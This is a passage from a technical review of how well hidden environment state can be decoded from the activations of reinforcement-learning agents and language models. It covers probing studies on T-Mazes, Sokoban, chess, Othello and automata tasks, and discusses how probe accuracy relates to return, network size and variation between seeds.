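Lambrechts and colleagues found that mutual information continued to change long after the agent's policy had become optimal. This is easier to explain by what the network is trained to output than by improvements in control.

With $k$ steps left to the junction, the correct value of walking on is $4 \times 0.98^k$, which is 1.46 at the start, 1.49 one step later and 3.92 on the last square before the junction. Because this value is different at every position, a network with perfectly accurate Q-values would have to encode the agent's exact position. It would also have to retain the cue until the junction, where the values of the two turns depend on it. Perfect value estimates therefore require all 6.67 bits.

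The policy needs much less accuracy, because the agent walks on whenever walking on has the highest estimate, even if every estimate is wrong. At the start, walking on is worth 1.46 and bumping into a wall is worth 1.33, because bumping incurs a 0.1 penalty and wastes a step. A network could estimate both values at half their true size and the agent would still move in the right direction. Its return would already be at the maximum, but the training objective would still correct the estimates and so favor a more accurate representation of position.

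This would account for both the plateau and the large share of information about position. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that approximating Q-values generally requires more information from the history than acting optimally does. They still expect similar results from methods that train a policy directly, because a policy's value function approaches the optimal one as the policy approaches the optimum, but they didn't test any. Counting steps down the corridor has no obvious use for a network that outputs only actions, so its mutual information might level off much lower, or at the same time as its return.

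### Information that falls during training

Lambrechts and colleagues ran an experiment that largely rules out the possibility that training just makes everything more decodable from the agent's activations. They added one or four extra variables to the environment, which drifted at random and did not affect the maze or the reward. The agent received a noisy reading of each variable at every step.

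As the GRU's return rose in the 50-step T-Maze, the GRU held more information about the maze and less about the extra variables. The same thing happened in the mountain task. Both trends continued after the policy became optimal.

An untrained network mixes all of its inputs together, so its memory state probably includes the newest readings of the irrelevant variables. Those readings alone give a lot of information about the belief, because the best estimate of each variable soon settles into moving about 62% of the way from the old estimate to the newest reading. The agent probably loses this information as it learns to filter the readings out.

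The filtering was far from complete. With four extra variables, the GRU's memory state still held more information about them than about the maze at the end of training, because four drifting variables contain so much information to begin with. The total information about all the variables could easily have fallen as the agent improved. Whether decodability rises with return therefore depends on which variable the researcher chooses to decode.

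The BRC was an exception, but it still fits the pattern. With four extra variables, it never reached a high return in the T-Maze, and its information about the maze didn't increase. Its information about the extra variables didn't fall even when there was only one of them.

The experiment separates the maze from noise, but it treats everything about the maze as relevant, including the agent's position. A curve for the cue alone might reach its maximum of one bit well before return begins to rise.

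### A Sokoban agent's plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) followed an agent's representations at much shorter intervals. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. It cannot pull boxes, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In Sokoban, unlike in the T-Maze, the agent sees the whole board, so there is no hidden environment state to decode. Bush and colleagues instead probed for the agent's own future behaviour. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later in the episode and, if so, from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. Each probe had five possible outputs: up, down, left, right and never.

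The agent's recurrent network has three layers, each with an 8-by-8 grid of memory cells that hold 32 numbers apiece, and each probe reads only the 32 numbers at the square it is classifying. "Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe that always gave that answer would have misleadingly high accuracy. Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score, which scores the probe on each of the five answers separately and averages the results. A probe that always answers "never" scores zero on the other four, so its macro F1 can't exceed 0.2.

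For the fully trained agent, the last-layer probe's scores for individual answers about the agent's movements average about 0.85. A probe that sees only the contents of the square gets about 0.23. The network therefore held information that a probe this small could not read from the board.

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million of 250 million training steps. At each checkpoint, they let the agent play new episodes and trained new probes on its activations. The probes' scores rose mostly near the beginning. After 50 million steps they were still somewhat below those for the finished agent, which suggests slow improvement over the rest of training.

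Bush and colleagues compared these probe scores with how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved only when made to wait for five steps at the start of the episode, which gave its network extra time to compute. Checkpoints with higher probe scores solved more levels this way. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient, and all the checkpoints come from a single agent.

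They also examined the network during the wait. In the finished agent, the plan decoded by the probes predicted its later moves better with each round of computation. This ability appeared early in training, and the checkpoints at which waiting improved the plan most were also those at which it helped the agent solve the most extra levels. This is more specific evidence of a link with performance than both measures rising during training. In separate experiments, altering the decoded plans changed the agent's behaviour.

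The number of extra levels solved measures how much an agent gains from time to think, which is different from its return. An agent that solved every level immediately would gain nothing from waiting, and neither would one too weak to solve any. The correlation therefore shows that better-formed plans go with a greater benefit from time to think, but not how probe scores relate to overall skill.

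Results from probing for an agent's own future are also hard to interpret, because probe scores would rise with skill even if the amount of planning stayed the same. Early in training, an agent acts more or less at random, and no activations can predict moves that depend on later random choices, so a low score is nearly guaranteed. As the agent's behaviour becomes consistent, its future becomes easier to predict from anything that reflects its policy. Probing for the layout of a T-Maze avoids this problem because the layout is equally predictable whatever the agent does.

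### When decodability and performance part ways

Some training curves show the opposite trend. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers to predict the actions of expert agents in a grid world. Each expert's subgoals were coloured squares, which it visited in a set order. At this stage the transformers learned by imitation. They saw the observations and actions but not the subgoals, and received no reward.

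Linear probes then predicted the expert's current subgoal from the transformer's activations. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time, because the four subgoals occur equally often in the training tasks. The probes were right about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network onwards. Near the output, however, they were less accurate on transformers trained for more than 100,000 steps than on those trained for less. These results are averages over ten transformers, so one unlucky run probably doesn't explain the difference.

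Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether the transformers could be steered through a task twice as long as those in training. They froze each transformer and added small controllers to its middle layer, each of which altered the activations to make the transformer pursue one subgoal. They then switched the controllers on in the right order. Transformers that had trained longer generally succeeded more often. This test measures how well someone who already knows the subgoals can steer a transformer, rather than how well it acts by itself. Still, there is no sign that the falling probe scores came with a general loss of ability.

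A likely reason is that the last layer, unlike the middle ones, only has to provide the next action, and different subgoals often require the same action. As training goes on, the last layer could drop the subgoal once earlier layers have used it to choose the action. The information may also remain there in a form that a linear probe can't read. Someone who probed only the last layer would have concluded that the transformer was losing track of the subgoal, even though it was still decodable from the middle layers.

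A probe can also become less accurate because the network has changed since the probe was trained. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that, in language models, a probe trained on the original model lost more accuracy on later versions than probes trained on each version. An apparent loss of information can therefore be partly a change in how the network stores it. This can't explain the transformer result, since Kobayashi and colleagues trained separate probes for each length of training.

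In the same paper, decodability and performance moved together in one training run but not in another. When the language model OLMo 2 was fine-tuned on example responses, its failures fell and its probe score jumped, and both then levelled off. A related model, trained by reinforcement learning on programming problems, got steadily worse at recalling information from its prompt over 2,400 training steps, while its probe score showed no trend. Each comparison covers only one training run, so they provide little evidence of how common these patterns are.

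The second case resembles runs in which Allchin could still decode the hidden state after reward had collapsed below the level of random play. Neither result contradicts the lower bound in the T-Maze, which only rules out high return without the necessary information. An agent that stops using that information can lose its return in a few updates, even if training does not erase it.

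## Do larger networks encode more of the hidden state?

"Scale" can mean the size of the network, the length of training or the size of the task, and each can change decodability on its own. For example, doubling the T-Maze corridor from 50 steps to 100 adds about one bit to a perfect agent's belief, whatever network the agent uses. A test of network size has to hold the task fixed and train every network for long enough. Few studies do this with networks trained on reward. Most of the evidence comes from networks trained to predict text or game moves, or to report the state directly.

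### Networks that estimate value

The fullest comparison is in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, where Hennig and colleagues trained recurrent networks on simulated mouse experiments. In the main experiment, a mouse smells an odour and receives a drop of liquid as a reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In the harder version, 10% of trials have no reward. At each 0.2-second step of the simulation, the network receives an odour, a reward or nothing. The hidden state consists of whether a reward is still on its way and how long the current wait has lasted, which gives 25 states.

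Just after an odour, there is a 10% chance that no reward is coming. If ten steps pass without a reward, the chance rises to about 21%, and after fourteen steps it reaches 100%. A network that tracks the belief has to follow this change while receiving no input.

The networks chose no actions and were trained only to estimate value, the discounted future reward, so competence here means predicting reward accurately. Hennig and colleagues measured it by comparing each network's errors in predicting reward with those of a model that computes exact beliefs.

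They trained twelve networks at each of six sizes, from 2 units to 100, and measured how closely the networks resembled beliefs in three ways. First, a linear regression predicted the 25 belief probabilities from the network's activity, scored by $R^2$, the share of the probabilities' variance it explained. Second, a linear decoder predicted the true state. Third, they measured how much longer the activity took to settle after an odour than after a reward, since exact beliefs take longer to settle after an odour.

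With 50 units, the regression explained 41% of the variance in the harder version before training and 67% after, so the untrained random network already reached well over half of the final score.

Networks with only two units estimated value about as well as the exact-belief model. Smaller networks still scored lower than larger ones on both the regression and the decoder, so decodability rose with size while competence stayed roughly level. This might be because larger networks have room to encode more than the task needs. But the scores of untrained networks also rose with size, so learning can't fully explain the increase. Only settling time separated trained networks from untrained ones at every size.

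### How width raises a score without learning

Part of the effect of network size comes from the regression. Its predictions are weighted sums of the network's activations, so with a two-unit network they can vary in only two independent directions, while the 25 belief probabilities can vary in 24.

Suppose a T-Maze agent stores its position as a single number that rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the junction. This number identifies the square exactly. But if the agent spends equal time on each of the 51 squares, a linear regression that predicts a separate 0-or-1 indicator for each square can explain at most 1/50 of the variance. A low $R^2$ for a two-unit network therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the information. The decoder isn't limited this strictly, because it is correct whenever the true state has the largest weighted sum.

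Width can also make a variable easier to decode. Suppose the hidden state is whether the last two symbols differ, and the memory state contains those symbols as $x$ and $y$, each 0 or 1. No linear probe can get all four combinations right from $x$ and $y$ alone. If the network also has a unit equal to $xy$, which is active only when both symbols are 1, a linear probe can compute the answer exactly as $x + y - 2xy$. A wide random network is more likely than a narrow one to contain units that together approximate $xy$. Testing the probe on held-out episodes doesn't remove this advantage, because the memory state does contain the information being decoded.

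Hennig and colleagues froze a network's random recurrent weights and trained only its value output. With suitably scaled initial weights, such networks estimated value nearly as well as fully trained ones, and linear readouts could recover beliefs and states from their activity. After an odour, however, this activity took about 200 steps to settle, compared with 15 for exact beliefs, so the networks had kept a long, general-purpose trace of recent inputs.

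Noise could favour wide networks too. Before fitting the regression and decoder, Hennig and colleagues added independent noise to each unit, with a standard deviation 5% of the unit's own. If $n$ units carry the same signal, averaging them divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so the average of 100 units has about one-seventh the noise of the average of two. Their main conclusions held at other noise levels, but they checked this only in 50-unit networks.

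The number of activations a probe reads can affect an agent's apparent advantage over a baseline, even when the agent stays the same. Bush and colleagues widened the probes for their Sokoban agent from one square of the network's memory to a 7-by-7 block, which increased the probe's input from 32 numbers to 1,568. The scores hardly improved, while those of baseline probes on the raw board improved much more, so the agent's advantage shrank.

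### Chess and Othello models

Researchers have compared sizes more often in networks that learn board games from lists of moves. The board is not part of these networks' input, so its current state is hidden from them, although the moves determine it completely. None of the networks compared below were trained with reward. All but those in the last comparison were trained to predict the next move or character.

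In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers on the same 16 million human chess games. One has 8 layers and the other 16, but both have 512 activations per layer, so the probes have the same number of inputs. For each square, a linear probe predicted one of 13 classes: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. The win rates are from 5,000 games against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level.

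| Layers | Best probe accuracy | Best accuracy, untrained network | Win rate, normal start | Win rate after 20 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 75.0% | 49.6% | 15.7% |
| 16 | 99.6% | 74.7% | 69.6% | 16.7% |

The larger model played much better, and its board was slightly easier to decode. Its decoding accuracy was half a percentage point higher, which reduces the average number of wrongly decoded squares per board from about 0.58 to 0.26. Untrained networks of the two sizes were almost equally decodable, so the difference probably comes from what the models learned. But there is only one trained model of each size, and the larger one is also the better player, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of skill. The larger model's advantage in play also nearly disappeared when games began with random moves.

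In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) studied Othello models with a wider range of depths, from one layer to eight. They trained the models on more than 20 million games of random legal moves. The smallest model chose a legal move about 95% of the time, and the larger ones did so over 99% of the time.

Probes on the first layer had similar accuracy whether the model had one, four or eight layers. In the eight-layer model, accuracy rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last three. A deeper model therefore encodes the board state more accurately by the end mainly because it has more layers to compute it, rather than because each layer is noticeably better.

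The first layer's accuracy of 90.8% is less impressive than it looks. A move in Othello can flip discs that are already on the board, but someone who ignored the flips would still get many squares right. Figures in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which examines baselines for probes, imply that disc placement alone gives an accuracy of about 80%. The first layer achieves only about half of the possible gain over that baseline, while the last layers achieve nearly all of it. These shares are rough because the baseline comes from a different Othello model.

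Hazineh and colleagues also tested whether the models used the decoded board. They altered the activations to represent a different position and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. The intervention worked about as well in a four-layer model with a single attention head (the component that brings in information from earlier moves) as in the largest model. It failed in one-layer models, even though the board could be decoded from them. In this case, a larger network made more use of the information, which probe accuracy alone would not show.

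Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that larger versions of several language models made fewer illegal Othello moves, but they did not report probe scores by model size. The larger models could therefore have a better representation of the board, or they could be making better use of an equally good one.

The choice of test games also affects the comparison. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) trained networks directly to report the full chess position after each move. Accuracy on real games soon levelled off, but accuracy on games of random legal moves still differed between the larger models. A network can rely on patterns in human play without fully learning how moves change the board. Karvonen's probes used human games, so their near-perfect scores may overstate how well either model would track an unusual position.

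### Language models

Larger general-purpose language models seem to encode more of the hidden state, but only up to a certain size. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* used Pythia, a family of models trained on text prediction. Each prompt paired six names with tasks, added distracting text and then asked for one person's task. The study used a probe on a middle layer to predict that task. Picking one of the six at random would be right 17% of the time.

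At the end of training, the probe's accuracy was at or barely above that baseline for the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. It was 65% to 71% for the models with 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion, with no clear gain from size among those three. Accuracy at the three larger sizes rose during training, so their width alone doesn't explain the high scores. In a related test, the two largest models gave the right answer only about 32% of the time. Some minimum size may be necessary for this kind of memory, but accuracy didn't increase steadily with size across the five models.

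Allchin tested four sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on counting tasks. Each model received a binary number one digit at a time, and the hidden state was the remainder when the number so far was divided by 3, 5 or 7. Allchin trained a small add-on to each model to output this remainder, using examples labelled with the right answer. The training used no reward, so the experiment tests how much state the models could be taught to encode, not how much they would learn from control. The table shows recovery averaged over the three divisors, with one training run for each combination of model size, divisor and number of digits.

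| Parameters | 8 digits | 16 digits | 24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 3 billion | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 14 billion | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Recovery depends far more on the length of the number than on the size of the model. For individual divisors, it falls from 0.48–0.62 at 8 digits to 0.13–0.25 at 24. The largest model outscores the smallest by an average of 0.04 at 8 digits, 0.08 at 16 and 0.01 at 24. The difference at 16 digits may reflect a real benefit, but recovery doesn't rise steadily across the sizes in between, and single runs aren't enough to estimate the noise.

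These scores are lower bounds on what the models could represent, because longer training or a larger add-on might have recovered more. If the training method limited the scores, extra capacity would make little difference.

Allchin also trained the 3-billion-parameter model on reward alone, in six runs of the 8-digit divide-by-7 task. The model chose about 80% of the digits itself and earned a reward if the final number was divisible by 7. In five runs, return climbed to roughly the best achievable level. In four of those it then collapsed below random play, and in the fifth it fell to about half the maximum. The sixth run never rose above its early plateau.

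The state often remained decodable after a collapse. At one collapsed checkpoint, return was 6% of the maximum, but a probe identified the remainder with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the seven remainders) of 0.78, compared with at most 0.20 by chance. Earlier in the same run, return was 66% of the maximum, but balanced accuracy was 0.38. Across the eleven trained checkpoints that Allchin probed, which come from only three runs, the correlation between return and balanced accuracy is 0.08.

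Before any reward training, the model scored 0.87, higher than all but one of those checkpoints. The original model is therefore a better baseline than chance for measuring what reward training added. Reward training of the 7-billion-parameter model produced no similar rise and fall in return to compare, so these runs are not evidence about the effect of size.

### What a fair comparison needs

The probes should receive the same number of inputs from every network. Varying depth at a fixed width, as Karvonen did, ensures this. For networks of different widths, a researcher could reduce each memory state to, say, 32 numbers before probing. The reduction may discard information, so it would be sensible to try several sizes and reduction methods.

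Each trained network also needs an untrained counterpart of the same width and architecture. If decoding accuracy improves equally with size in both, the trend is no evidence that larger networks learn more about the hidden state. The agents should be matched on return, because otherwise decoding may be more accurate for a larger network only because it has learned the task better. One way is to choose checkpoints with the same return, though a small network may need more training to reach it. The agents should process the same set of histories, so that differences in behaviour don't make the state easier to predict for some of them.

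| Study | Trained on | Same number of probe inputs | Untrained control at each size | Matched on competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hennig and colleagues | Value estimation | No | Yes | Roughly, on value error |
| Karvonen | Prediction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hazineh and colleagues | Prediction | Yes | No | No |
| Allchin, four sizes | Labelled states | No | No | No |

No published study appears to have varied the size of a reward-trained agent that chooses its own actions while applying all of these controls. The claim that larger agents encode more of the hidden state because they control their environment better is therefore untested.

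If T-Maze agents of different sizes all earned a perfect return, the best probe would decode the cue equally well from each of them. How much they encode about position could still differ with size, so position is a better place to look for an effect.

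## Do failed training runs encode less than successful ones?

Agents usually encode less of the hidden environment state on tasks they fail to learn than on tasks they learn well. This comparison is between different tasks, though, and a hard task could lower return and decodability for separate reasons. A stricter test would compare runs on the same task that differ only in their seed, but very few published results allow that. Most of the evidence for both comparisons comes from Allchin's *When Does Reward Teach State?*, a single-author preprint from July 2026.

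### Hidden automata

Each of Allchin's tasks uses a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that moves between them by a fixed rule as it reads symbols. The agent sees the symbols but not the state. At each step the agent chooses a symbol, but the automaton reads that symbol only half the time and otherwise reads a random one. The reward comes only at the end, and is 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. The parity task has two states, even and odd, and even is the accepting state.

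Anyone who knows the rule can compute the best achievable return exactly by working backwards from the end. Let $\delta(q,a)$ be the state that follows $q$ when the automaton reads $a$, and let $V_t(q)$ be the best possible chance of winning from state $q$ at step $t$. Then

$$V_t(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_a V_{t+1}(\delta(q,a)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{mean}_a V_{t+1}(\delta(q,a)).$$

The first term applies when the automaton reads the agent's symbol, and the second applies when it reads a random one.

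With one symbol left in the parity task, the formula gives 0.75 from either state, so none of the earlier choices affect a perfect player's chances. Only the last choice does, and the right one depends on whether the count so far is odd or even.

Allchin also trains a network of the same type on strings labelled with the true state, to check that it can hold the state. Its accuracy is close to 100%, even on strings longer than those in training. So if a probe does badly on an agent trained with reward, the agent probably didn't learn the state. Allchin calls this a perception gap. In a planning gap, the probe can recover the state but the agent still controls the automaton poorly.

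### When return and decodability disagree

Allchin first trained agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a fairly simple algorithm that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than predicted. On parity, ten seeds with five times the usual training still averaged the same return as random play, and the probe barely beat its baseline. A2C did much better on the divide-by-3 task, where the agent wins if the symbols form a binary number divisible by 3. The table's random-play figures follow from the task rules.

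| Task | Normalised return, random play | Normalised return, trained agent | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, A2C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Divide by 3, A2C | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Divide by 3, A2C with longer training | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| String must end in 1000 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The first two tasks may differ partly because earlier choices matter in the divide-by-3 task. If the remainder is 2 with one digit left, the next remainder will be 1 or 2, so the agent has already lost. It can earn more reward by avoiding that remainder, so it benefits from tracking the state before the last step.

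The last row shows a planning gap, but the agent may have failed because it couldn't tell how much time was left, not because it didn't use the state. To win, it has to produce a 1 exactly four symbols from the end and then three 0s, which requires both the state and the time left. Counting steps would help only if the agent also had the episode's length, which ranged from 4 to 32 symbols in training.

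An agent that always knows the state but ignores time, and repeatedly tries to produce 1000, would win about 15% of the time in a long episode, compared with 32% for a perfect player. Its normalised return would be about 0.46, close to the 0.41 that Allchin measured. It would also spend about 35% of its steps in the most common state, so no probe could have a gap above 0.65. If the trained agent behaved in roughly this way, its probe gap of 0.62 was close to the maximum, and poor timing could account for most of the lost return.

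Conversely, an agent can earn a high return without a decodable state, because return may depend on much less than the full state. In a divide-by-7 task with eight digits, of which the agent controls 80%, Allchin computed the best return for players that remember only the most recent symbols. Random play earns 0.18 of the maximum, while a player that remembers one symbol can earn 0.71 and one that remembers four can earn 0.96.

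The lower bound from the T-Maze is also weak here. An agent that chooses between 0 and 1 reveals at most one bit about the state with each choice, but identifying one of seven equally likely states takes about 2.8 bits. Good choices therefore don't guarantee that a probe can identify the state.

Across tasks, the probe gap has weak negative rank correlations with Allchin's two measures of behaviour (−0.29 and −0.25). This doesn't mean that encoding the state hurts performance, because the largest possible gap differs between tasks and the correlations partly reflect that difference. A barcode checksum task and a task requiring strings ending in 101 had nearly the same return, but their probe gaps were 0.03 and 0.65.

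### A stronger training algorithm

Before investigating why A2C had failed, Allchin wrote down two possible explanations. The algorithm might be too weak, or a single reward at the end might give too little guidance, in which case a different scheme for crediting actions should help. The experiment crossed two algorithms with two credit schemes on parity and divide-by-3, with five seeds per combination.

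Switching from A2C to the stronger algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raised the probe gap substantially when the credit scheme stayed the same. PPO makes several updates from each batch of episodes and limits how far each update can change the policy. Switching the credit scheme had less effect. One scheme gave every action in an episode the full final reward, while the other gave less to actions further from the end.

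So the algorithm, rather than the task or the network, can cause a perception gap. Even with PPO, agents recovered only part of the state, and the amount varied from seed to seed.

### A test on 153 new automata

Allchin then generated 153 random automata with three to seven states and two or three symbols, and trained five PPO agents on each. An automaton counted as a perception gap if recovery, averaged over the five seeds, was below 0.5. The remaining automata counted as planning gaps if the normalised return was below 0.85, and as solved otherwise.

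| Average recovery | Return of at least 0.85 | Return below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 26 automata | 21 automata |
| Below 0.5 | 2 automata | 104 automata |

Return was high on more than half of the automata where the probe recovered the state, and on hardly any of the others. The correlation between high return and state recovery, each treated as a yes-or-no variable, is 0.64. This is the best evidence that poor control and poor encoding occur together, and the association is much stronger than the correlations with the raw probe gap suggest.

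The classification of perception gaps is also fairly robust. A nonlinear probe on the same activations gave the same classification for 103 of the 106. Raising the recovery threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the number of perception gaps from 86 to 116. Allchin also checked whether the probe was being tested on distinctions that a good player doesn't need, by merging states that have the same value and the same best actions for any number of remaining steps. This simplified 28 of the automata but didn't change any classifications.

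The threshold for return matters more. Only 16 of the 47 automata with a recovered state would count as solved at a threshold of 0.90. Normalised return also includes reward that random play would earn. If return is rescaled so that random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, only 13 of the 47 reach 0.85.

### Why some automata are hard to learn

Whether an automaton is a permutation automaton predicted most of the perception gaps before training. In a permutation automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. The divide-by-3 automaton is an example. Reading a digit $d$ changes the remainder $r$ to $(2r + d) \bmod 3$, so a 0 takes remainders 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 2 and 1, while a 1 takes them to 1, 0 and 2. Different remainders stay different, and the current remainder depends on every digit so far.

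The automaton for strings ending in 1000 is not a permutation automaton, because a 1 takes every state to the same state. Nothing before that 1 affects later states, so a short memory is enough to track the state.

Of the 103 permutation automata in the test, 86 had perception gaps, compared with 20 of the 50 others. These rates don't describe automata in general, because Allchin deliberately included many of the kind expected to be hardest, which make up only about 1% of suitable random automata.

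Allchin's explanation is that random symbols quickly hide the effect of early actions. Suppose $m$ random digits follow an action in a divide-by-$k$ task, where $k$ is odd. They turn the current number into one of $2^m$ consecutive numbers, all equally likely. Any two sets of $2^m$ consecutive numbers differ by at most one in how many multiples of $k$ they contain. The chance of winning therefore differs between starting states by at most $1/2^m$, or about 3 percentage points after five random digits.

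In the parity task, a single random symbol makes odd and even equally likely, which removes the effect completely. The last action does matter, but it doesn't help much at first either, because a network that can't yet distinguish odd from even wins half the time whether it chooses 0 or 1.

In some other automata, an early action affects the outcome for much longer. For instance, if three consecutive 0s lose the game for good, the starting state can still change the chance of winning by about 0.30 after 16 random steps. The final reward then contains useful information about an early mistake.

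This argument applies to an agent that hasn't yet learned to respond to the symbols, and Allchin doesn't claim that such an agent can't learn. An agent in the parity task could remember one random symbol and repeat it later, which would cancel the symbol's effect. Agents did recover the state in 17 of the permutation automata. The argument also largely fails to explain the 20 perception gaps in other automata, where the effect of early actions tends to persist. Allchin attributes these gaps to a mixture of shortcuts that earn reward and failures of optimisation, and found no structural property that predicts them.

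The same mechanism could explain much of the correlation of 0.64. If a task's structure hides the effects of actions, the agent has trouble learning both the state and a good policy. Encoding and performance would then be correlated across tasks, even if runs that encode more within a task don't get more reward.

### Better and worse seeds on one task

We would need each run's return and probe score to separate these possibilities, using runs on the same task with the same algorithm and amount of training. Allchin's held-out test averages over seeds, and averages with error bars aren't enough to tell them apart.

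On the divide-by-5 task, three PPO runs had an average return of 0.50 (standard deviation 0.22) and an average probe gap of 0.17 (standard deviation 0.16). These figures would fit, for example, returns of 0.34, 0.34 and 0.81 and gaps of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.40. The correlation between return and gap would then be 1 if the run with the highest return also had the largest gap, and −0.5 if one of the other runs had it. The published averages and standard deviations would be the same in both cases, so they don't show whether runs with lower returns had smaller gaps.

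Allchin reports both return and probe accuracy for three reward-trained runs of the language model Qwen2.5-3B on the divide-by-7 task. The two measures were almost uncorrelated over the course of those runs, but changes during training could obscure a difference between seeds. In three cases, the appendix has measurements for two seeds at the same training iteration. The table compares these, using balanced accuracy as the probe score.

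| Iteration | Better seed: return | Better seed: probe | Worse seed: return | Worse seed: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 225 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.54 |

The seed with the higher return had the lower probe score in two of the three cases, and only a slightly higher one in the third. These scores come from a probe at the position where the model chooses its next digit. With a linear probe at the end of the symbol log, the higher-return seed had the lower score in all three cases.

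Three comparisons are far too few to show that better seeds encode less. This model is also unusual because the state was highly decodable before any reward training. A failed run could therefore keep information that a randomly initialised network would have had to learn. Still, these are the only paired values by seed in the preprint, and they don't support the idea that failed runs don't encode the state.

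Other studies with several seeds have similar limitations. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* reports that twelve networks explained an average of 67% of belief variance on the harder mouse task, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. That implies a standard deviation of about 7 points between networks, so some resembled beliefs more than others. But the paper doesn't compare this variation with value error, and training brought the networks' reward prediction errors close to those of the exact-belief model, so there was little failure to explain.

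The correlations from Lambrechts and colleagues combine runs with checkpoints, and Yamin and colleagues reported only averages for their ForkWorld agents.

In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained 20 LSTM agents to find and pick up a red ball in a grid world within 32 steps. Each agent saw only the small area in front of it. A linear probe for the number of steps taken so far had an average $R^2$ of 0.84, up from 0.52 before training, and the score rose in 19 of the 20 runs. The step count mattered to these agents because the reward shrank with time, though it isn't hidden in the same sense as a T-Maze cue. The paper gives only the average probe scores for trained and untrained networks, so it doesn't show whether the step count was easier to decode from the more successful agents. All 20 agents also met the paper's criterion for having learned the task.

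### Successful and failed episodes

*ALER* (2026), which introduces an agent with a rewritable memory, compares episodes instead of runs. It uses a T-Maze where extra rules can change which way a cue tells the agent to turn. In one difficult version, a probe on one of the network's activation vectors identified the required turn with 0.70 accuracy over all episodes. A probe trained and tested only on successful episodes reached 0.87.

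Much of the increase could come from selecting episodes by outcome, so it may not show that the agent fails when it loses track of the answer. In a successful episode, the agent makes the required turn by definition, so any trace of its decision is enough to identify that turn, even if the agent guessed. In a failed episode, the same trace would indicate the wrong turn.

The probes for separate pieces of information are easier to interpret. Over all episodes, they decoded the original cue from the same activation vector with an accuracy of 0.98, but two of the rules with accuracies of only 0.70 and 0.64. Accuracies were lower from the rewritable memory alone: 0.85 for the cue, and 0.59 and 0.47 for the rules. The 0.98 still means that the agent rarely lost the cue altogether, so failed episodes more likely involved losing track of a rule or not combining the rules correctly with the cue.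 But this comparison is within trained agents, and a training run could fail for a different reason from the one that makes a good agent fail occasionally.

### How reliably can we tell good runs from bad ones?

On some tasks, runs with different seeds differ enough to make a comparison worthwhile. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports the returns of 50 seeds for each method in a simulated gene therapy task. When agents had no access to a hidden variable representing the cause of later events, the seeds split into a dense group with low returns and a broad range with higher ones, a split that an average would hide. In 16 of the 50, the agent completed the causal step at most 15% of the time by the end of training. When the same algorithm had access to that variable, all seeds finished with similarly high returns. The paper analyses only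 the agents' behaviour, not what their hidden states encode.

The ranking of seeds can also depend on how researchers measure success. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents with identical settings had test success rates ranging from about 26% to 67%. The seed with the highest success rate over the last 100 training episodes among those listed, 68%, ranked only sixth in testing, with 53%. A researcher who compared probe scores with training success for some seeds and test success for others could easily miss a real relationship.

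Even repeated tests of the same agent give different results. In a separate experiment, Reveron-Fonseca trained 30 LSTM agents on the ball task and tested each one several times with its weights fixed. The correlation between two sets of test scores was 0.81. Random variation in the test therefore weakens any correlation with probe scores. In the standard formula,

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability of return} \times \text{reliability of probe}}.$$

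With a reliability of 0.81 for return and a perfect probe, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.45.

A simple label of "successful" or "failed" is much less reliable. Reveron-Fonseca counted a task as learned when an agent passed a threshold, usually a success rate of 75%, at two consecutive checks during training. By this rule, 26 of the 30 agents succeeded. When the same saved checkpoints played the episodes again with different random choices, the label changed for 8 of the 30. Random variation in testing accounted for 76% of the differences in the label between seeds, though this estimate is quite uncertain. That leaves a reliability of 0.24, which would shrink a true correlation of 0.50 to about 0.24.

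These figures are specific to one task and one algorithm, and the labels would be more reliable on a task where agents either win almost always or play at random. But the figures show why a handful of seeds isn't enough. With five runs, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Detecting a measured correlation of 0.50 with 80% probability takes about 29 runs. A correlation of 0.45 takes about 37, and 0.24 takes about 130.

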